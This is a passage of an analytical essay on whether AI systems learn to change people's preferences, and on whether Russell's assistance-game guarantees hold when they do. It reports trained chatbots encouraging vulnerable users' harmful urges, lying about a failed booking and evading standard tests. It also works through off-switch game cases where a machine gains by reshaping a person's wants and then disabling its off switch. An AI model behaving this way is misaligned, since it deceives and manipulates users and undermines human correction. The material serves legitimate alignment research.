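| Setting | What the model learned to do | What changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it | Nothing, since the urge was already there |
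| Someone asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | Beliefs |
| Someone wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | Behaviour |
| Someone asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | Nothing measured |

Nobody instructed the model to do any of this, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users gullible. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

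A simple example shows why training can produce such targeting. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 90% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while the gullible 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns approval in 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4% of conversations, and giving everyone encouragement earns it in only 11.6%. Giving encouragement to the gullible users and honest advice to the rest earns it in 90%. Training that rewards approval will favour this targeted approach, even though the gain is small.

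The behaviour is also hard to detect, because 98% of conversations look fine. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted the gullible 2% scored about the same as the original model. The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this helped little even when the examples made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and discouraged users from travelling instead.

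Williams and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that training for approval rewards a model for influencing users, but less evidence about changing preferences. Their simulated users had fixed dispositions, so the model could gain by finding gullible people but not by making others gullible. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did no more harm than in shorter ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would learn to cultivate a dependent user over months, which is closer to what Russell fears.

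Related cases have involved real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and coauthors, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

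### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested how flattering chatbots affect the people who use them. The researchers first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

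In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, participants held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

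These experiments mostly measured beliefs, such as whether someone was in the right, and intentions to act. A greater willingness to return to a chatbot might mark the start of a new preference or just reflect one pleasant conversation. The results also reveal an incentive to flatter, because people rate flattery highly and want more of it. A user whose views have become more extreme resembles Russell's predictable clicker. But a chatbot would have an incentive to make her views more extreme only if this also made her easier to please, and neither group of researchers tested this.

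### Persuading people on instruction

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well humans and AI systems can persuade people. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system without being told which it was. In the first three, the humans and AI systems tried to persuade participants to support a policy, such as one of ten policies on British public affairs. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

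The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that used the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

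This suggests that much of the advantage came from the amount of information. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Most of the change in attitudes may therefore have been a change in beliefs, which Carroll and colleagues generally wouldn't count as a change in θ. Such a change could still harm someone who acts on false beliefs.

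The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants discussed the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

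The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time. Most of them therefore probably didn't acquire a lasting wish to give more to the charity. But each participant had only a single conversation of about ten minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

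The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people, so the results can't show that a system trained for some other purpose would try to. But they make any incentive to influence people more worrying, because a system with that incentive may now be better at changing people's minds than a world champion debater, at least in writing.

### How to test for lasting changes in preferences

None of these experiments combines a system that has learned to influence people for its own reward with a measure of what those people want months later. A study that did would have to start with people who had not used the system before, because Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that switching a system off doesn't restore the people it has already changed. Researchers could randomly assign these people to three groups:

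- one using a feed or chatbot trained to maximise engagement over several months;
- one using the same system with the same content, but trained only on how people respond to the next item;
- one without the system.

If preferences changed more in the first group than in the second, the difference would suggest that the incentive to plan ahead was the cause. The comparison with the third group would show the system's total influence, including side effects. The researchers would also have to check whether the system earned more reward from people after their preferences changed. Otherwise they might mistake an accidental change for one that training had favoured.

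To separate preferences from beliefs, researchers could give everyone the same facts and then offer choices with real costs, such as how to divide £20 between themselves, a charity and a political campaign. They should offer these choices outside the system, so that the way it presents options can't affect the answer, and repeat them months after people have stopped using it. They would also need to record which accounts and groups each person still follows, because a woman who still reads a hundred alarming posts a day may appear to have a new and settled preference when the posts are only renewing the same belief.

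Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a simple comparison needs about 15.7/d² people in each group:

| Size of the effect | People needed in each group | With a good measure of their earlier preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, as for attitudes on X | 1,100 | 400 |
| 0.03, about the size of Stray and colleagues' result | 17,400 | 6,300 |
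| 0.017, if 14% of an effect of 0.12 remained | 56,000 | 20,000 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a person's earlier and later answers, which reduces the number of participants needed by 64%. The 14% is the share of the AI systems' effect on attitudes that remained at Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 participants in six groups but received only 3,739 responses to their final survey, so a study of this kind would probably need a platform's help.

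It would also raise an ethical problem, because if Russell is right, the researchers would be giving thousands of people a system that manipulates them. Williams and colleagues cite ethics and cost as reasons they didn't repeatedly train their models on real people. A platform that already trains its feed to maximise long-term engagement could avoid part of this problem by giving a random group of new users a version without that incentive, then comparing what they and other new users want a year later.

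## What proponents concede and which guarantees survive

Russell and his colleagues have acknowledged since 2019 that changing preferences are a problem for their proposal, and their admissions have become more serious. Often in the same publications, they cite results they have proved about assistance games as reasons to trust the approach. The main proofs assume that the machine can't change what a person wants.

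### The admissions in order

In his 2019 slides, Russell lists plastic preferences among the difficulties that real people present, but he states a theorem that the "robot is provably beneficial" with no exception for people whose preferences change.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell assumes fixed preferences only "for now". Carroll and colleagues cite the book for its warning that a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. By 2019, Russell had admitted that the assumption is false and that influence is a danger, but he treated fixed preferences as a simplification that later work could remove.

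In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, his essay in the 2022 collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, Russell refers readers to Pettigrew's book for the philosophical problem of how to decide for someone whose preferences change. He offers no solution to the practical problem of removing an AI system's incentive to change those preferences. He includes both among the open problems, shortly after a list of guarantees, and doesn't say whether the guarantees depend on solving them.

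In *If We Succeed*, from spring 2022, Russell adds that a machine could gradually mould someone's preferences by subtly changing her surroundings. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with those in power. He then assumes "for the sake of argument" that researchers can overcome this obstacle and all the others, and turns to how to get safe designs adopted.

The most far-reaching admission is in the 2024 paper that Russell co-wrote on the dynamic-reward model. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a straightforward solution exists, even for a machine that fully knows people's preferences, and suggest that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal for someone whose preferences change. They add that the difficulty would remain even if companies cared only about their users' welfare, and that commercial pressure makes it worse.

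The latest statement is *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), by Russell and four Berkeley colleagues. They say their proofs need any changes in preferences to be set before play begins, and they don't discuss machines that influence people.

### The off-switch game

The best-known guarantee concerns whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that is uncertain about its objective instead. It has thought of an act that would be worth U to a woman, and it has three options:

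- It can act at once without consulting her, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth U, and if she switches it off, the result is worth 0.

She knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. Suppose U is equally likely to be 5 or −5. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. If the machine waits, she allows the act when U is 5 and stops it when U is −5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, so the machine waits.

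In general, the machine's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its next best option:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. But the incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the machine assigns a 90% probability to the act being good, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4.5, so Δ is only 0.5. At complete certainty, Δ is 0. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article on "fully-updated deference" concerns this limit, where a machine has learned all it can about a person's preferences and has no further reason to defer to her.

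Human error can make the incentive to wait negative. Suppose the human gives the wrong verdict with probability e, and the machine is again 90% sure that the act is good. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 4.5 − 5e. This is less than 4, the value of acting without waiting, if e is above 0.1, so the machine should ignore anyone who is wrong more than one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer its off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

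Preference changes that the machine doesn't cause also weaken the guarantee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her opinion of the act will reverse between her verdict and the result. When she approves, the act is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 by her later preferences. She approves half the time, so waiting is worth 2 instead of 2.5. That is still better than acting at once or switching off, so in this game the machine should keep consulting her even though her preferences may change.

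### When the machine can change her verdict

Chance determines U before the game begins, and none of the machine's three options affects it. Now suppose the machine can change the woman before it asks her, so that she values the act at 5 whatever it was originally worth to her. For comparison, suppose it could also mislead her about what the act involves, so that she always approves but would value the result as she did before.

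| Machine's plan | Value by her original preferences | Value by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her verdict | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mislead her, then wait | 0 | 0 |
| Change what she wants, then wait | 0 | 5 |

If designers score the machine by her later preferences, it will change her preferences, because doing so scores 5 instead of 2.5. It still waits for her verdict, and she could still switch it off, but she never will. Its deference no longer protects her, because by her original preferences the act is worth 0, the same as if the machine had never asked her.

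In the row about misleading her, the machine gains nothing by tricking her into approving, because it will get 5 or −5 depending on what the act is really worth to her. An assistance game therefore still removes the incentive to lie about the act, but it leaves an incentive to change what she wants. In practice, a machine might change what she wants by lying, for instance by telling her false stories about city life until she no longer wants to live in a city.

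The attempt to change her doesn't have to be reliable. If it works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves her as she was, the machine can expect 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75, which is more than the 2.5 it gets by leaving her alone. According to the forum post *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a truly human-compatible machine would regularly ask people what they want. Asking wouldn't help here, because the machine can change her before it asks.

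Even a small chance of human error can remove the remaining deference. Once the machine has changed her preferences, it is sure that she values the act at 5, so its incentive to wait is 0. If there is a one in a hundred chance that she will press the off switch by accident, waiting is worth 4.95 and acting without her is worth 5, which gives the machine a reason to disable the switch.

None of this refutes the theorem, which only covers the choice between acting, waiting and switching off. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend their game to represent more complicated situations, including deception, coercion and long interactions, and they believe its main lesson will still apply. They attribute the machine's incentive to defer to its uncertainty about what the human wants and her skill at choosing it. The machine can remove that uncertainty by changing what she wants. Her skill at choosing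 does not protect her from this, because she then chooses perfectly well by the preferences the machine gave her.

### Scoring by her original preferences

An obvious fix is to score the machine by the preferences she had at the start. Changing her preferences is then worth 0 and waiting is worth 2.5, so the machine leaves them alone and asks her.

This works only while her verdicts reveal those original preferences. Suppose the machine has learned that the act was worth 5 to her at the start. Over the next ten years, without any influence from the machine, she comes to dislike the act and would now switch the machine off. By her original preferences, acting without her is worth 5 and letting her switch it off is worth 0, so the machine has the same reason to disable its off switch as one with a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that if a human's choices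 are random and unconnected with U, waiting for that person's verdict never beats the better of the other two options.

If the machine is scored by her later preferences, she can still switch it off, but the off switch doesn't protect her from the machine's influence. Scoring by her original preferences does protect her, but the machine may stop obeying her once she has changed. In this small game, scoring by the preferences she would have had without the machine avoids both failures, because the machine gains nothing by changing her and still obeys her if she changes on her own.

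But if the machine accidentally changes her preferences, her verdict no longer shows what she would have wanted otherwise. The machine may then have a reason to ignore her just when she most wants to correct it, though she might be wrong about what she would have wanted.

For any of these ways of scoring, one can prove that the best policy scores well. Whether that policy benefits the woman depends on whether the designers chose the right measure, which the proof assumes.

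### The other guarantees

Russell lists three more results in both of his 2022 essays. The closest to the promise of provable benefit is that assistance has non-negative value, meaning that a machine that solves an assistance game leaves people at least as well off as they would be without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says this holds under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's prior. The support is the set of reward parameters the machine considers possible.

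The off-switch game shows why one would expect such a result. The machine can always switch itself off and get 0, so if its probabilities are accurate, its best option is worth at least 0 on average. But if it wrongly rules out that the act is harmful, it may go ahead and do harm.

If the act is worth either 5 or −5, influence lowers the woman's expected value from 2.5 to 0, which is no worse than having no machine. If the bad version is instead worth −20, waiting for her honest verdict is still worth 2.5, because she refuses the bad version. But suppose the machine first changes her so that she values either version at 5. By her original preferences, the result is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5, so she would have been better off without the machine. The guarantee still holds by her new preferences, because they value the result at 5.

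The condition on the prior also causes trouble when people change on their own. In the basic game, each possible θ describes someone who never changes, so a machine that considers only constant values of θ assigns zero probability to the truth about a woman whose θ rises from 0.49 to 0.80. Its designers could let it consider every path θ might take, but they would then have to decide which points on the path determine whether the machine has benefited her.

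Another result is that a machine will generally be "minimally invasive". If it doesn't know whether people care about some feature of the world, it leaves that feature alone. In the 2019 slides, Russell explains that this usually makes sense because people have already been acting on their preferences, so the state of the world reflects them. But if a woman's tastes have changed, her house may still reflect the old ones, and a machine that leaves everything in place will preserve what she no longer wants.

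This result doesn't protect preferences themselves in either the basic assistance game or the dynamic-reward model, because neither allows her reward function to score changes in her own preferences. If it could, a machine that doesn't know how she would feel about a change in her tastes might leave them alone, as it would leave a vase on a table.

Russell also says that a machine that knows nothing about people's preferences will still take actions that give them more options. This result depends less than the others on what someone's preferences are, because more options are useful for most purposes. But it gives little protection against influence, since a machine can cover a woman's desk with paperclip catalogues without taking any options away from her.

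### Whether newer work drops the assumption

*AssistanceZero* is the largest demonstration so far that assistance games can produce a useful assistant. A player builds a house in Minecraft with the assistant's help. The player sees the finished design as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant has to infer it from the player's actions. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and every incorrect one loses 1.

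With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. Human participants in a study rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

In this game, θ is the blueprint. It is drawn at random at the start of each episode and doesn't change during it, so the game still assumes fixed preferences. That is reasonable for building a house from a plan. But because the assistant cannot alter the blueprint, its success is not evidence of how such an assistant would treat someone whose preferences it could influence.

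The researchers argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's score depends on the person's real goal and not on her feedback. This matches the off-switch table's row on misleading the woman. They hope to train chatbots the same way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. A chatbot that fooled the user without completing the task would still get a low score.

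In effect, this plan scores the whole conversation by what the user wanted at the start. Suppose someone asks for help applying for a job at a bank and realises halfway through that she doesn't want to work in a bank. The judge would still reward the chatbot for finishing the application. The chatbot would get no extra reward for making her want something easier, but it might get more by talking her out of her doubts. Whether it learned to do that would depend on whether the simulated users changed their minds during training.

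*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* relaxes the assumption more than *AssistanceZero* does, but each round is separate, so the assistant's actions today don't affect what a person wants tomorrow.

In a version of the paper's example, a woman wants one of ten fruits each morning and can tell the assistant only by pressing one of nine buttons. They both score 1 if it serves the fruit she wanted. A fixed arrangement that gives a button to every fruit except the one she wants least often would get her the right fruit on at least 90% of mornings. If her wishes follow a sequence fixed in advance, the paper's algorithms let the two of them learn to score, in the long run, at least about 63% of what the best arrangement would have scored. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

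Suppose an adversary chooses her wish each morning after studying how the two have played so far. The researchers prove that it can always find a fruit the assistant will get wrong at least half the time. If the assistant is more likely than not to understand each of nine fruits, each of those nine must have its own button, and the tenth has no button that the assistant will probably read correctly. The two therefore average at most 50%, which is less than about 57% (63% of 90%).

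The adversary in the impossibility proof makes her as hard to serve as possible, whereas a machine that influences her would score better by making her easier to serve. If it could make her want a mango every morning, it would score 100% by always serving mangoes. By the paper's measure, this would be perfect assistance, because the measure compares the machine's score with the best possible score for the wishes she actually had. The proof therefore doesn't show that influence makes assistance fail, and the measure wouldn't reveal the influence either.

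### How serious the admissions are

One can treat changing preferences as an ordinary research problem. Most theories start from simplifications, and Russell's colleagues have already extended the basic game to people who make mistakes and people who don't yet know what they like. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes work on learning people's preferences as "first attempts at formalizing the problem". Letting preferences (θ) vary between rounds is the gradual progress one would expect from a young field.

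Carroll and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to help someone who changes. They also point out that societies have learned to live with proven impossibility results about combining different people's preferences.

The comparison with combining different people's preferences helps more with the philosophical problem than with the practical one. People can accept an imperfect voting rule partly because the rule doesn't change what voters want. Even a perfect rule would give them no protection if an election official could change everyone's mind before the vote.

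Others may conclude that the admissions undercut the programme's central promise. Russell says that uncertainty about objectives is crucial to building systems "of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans", but acceptable help is a much weaker standard than provable benefit. Preference change also differs from human error and ignorance, where there is a correct θ to find. The problem is likely to get worse as machines improve, because a more capable machine can probably change people more. This criticism of the word "provably" seems fair. Nobody has proved that an assistance game benefits people whom the machine can change, and such a proof would first need an account of what benefits them.

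The admissions may not defeat Russell's main aim, which is to prevent machines from causing a catastrophe. Suppose a machine can raise the value a woman places on any act by at most 10 points, and it proposes an act that is equally likely to be worth 5 or −1,000 to her. The machine still gains by influencing her, because she will value the act at 15 if it is good. But if it is bad, she will value it at −990 and refuse it, so waiting for her decision is still worth 2.5 on average by her original preferences. The off switch can therefore protect her from a disaster even if it can't stop the machine from gradually changing her tastes.

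That protection depends on a limit to how far the machine can change her. If it could keep adding 10 points, she would approve of the disaster after just over a hundred rounds. Russell's promise covers machines of any intelligence, so he would have to show that such a limit exists or design a machine that gains nothing by approaching it.
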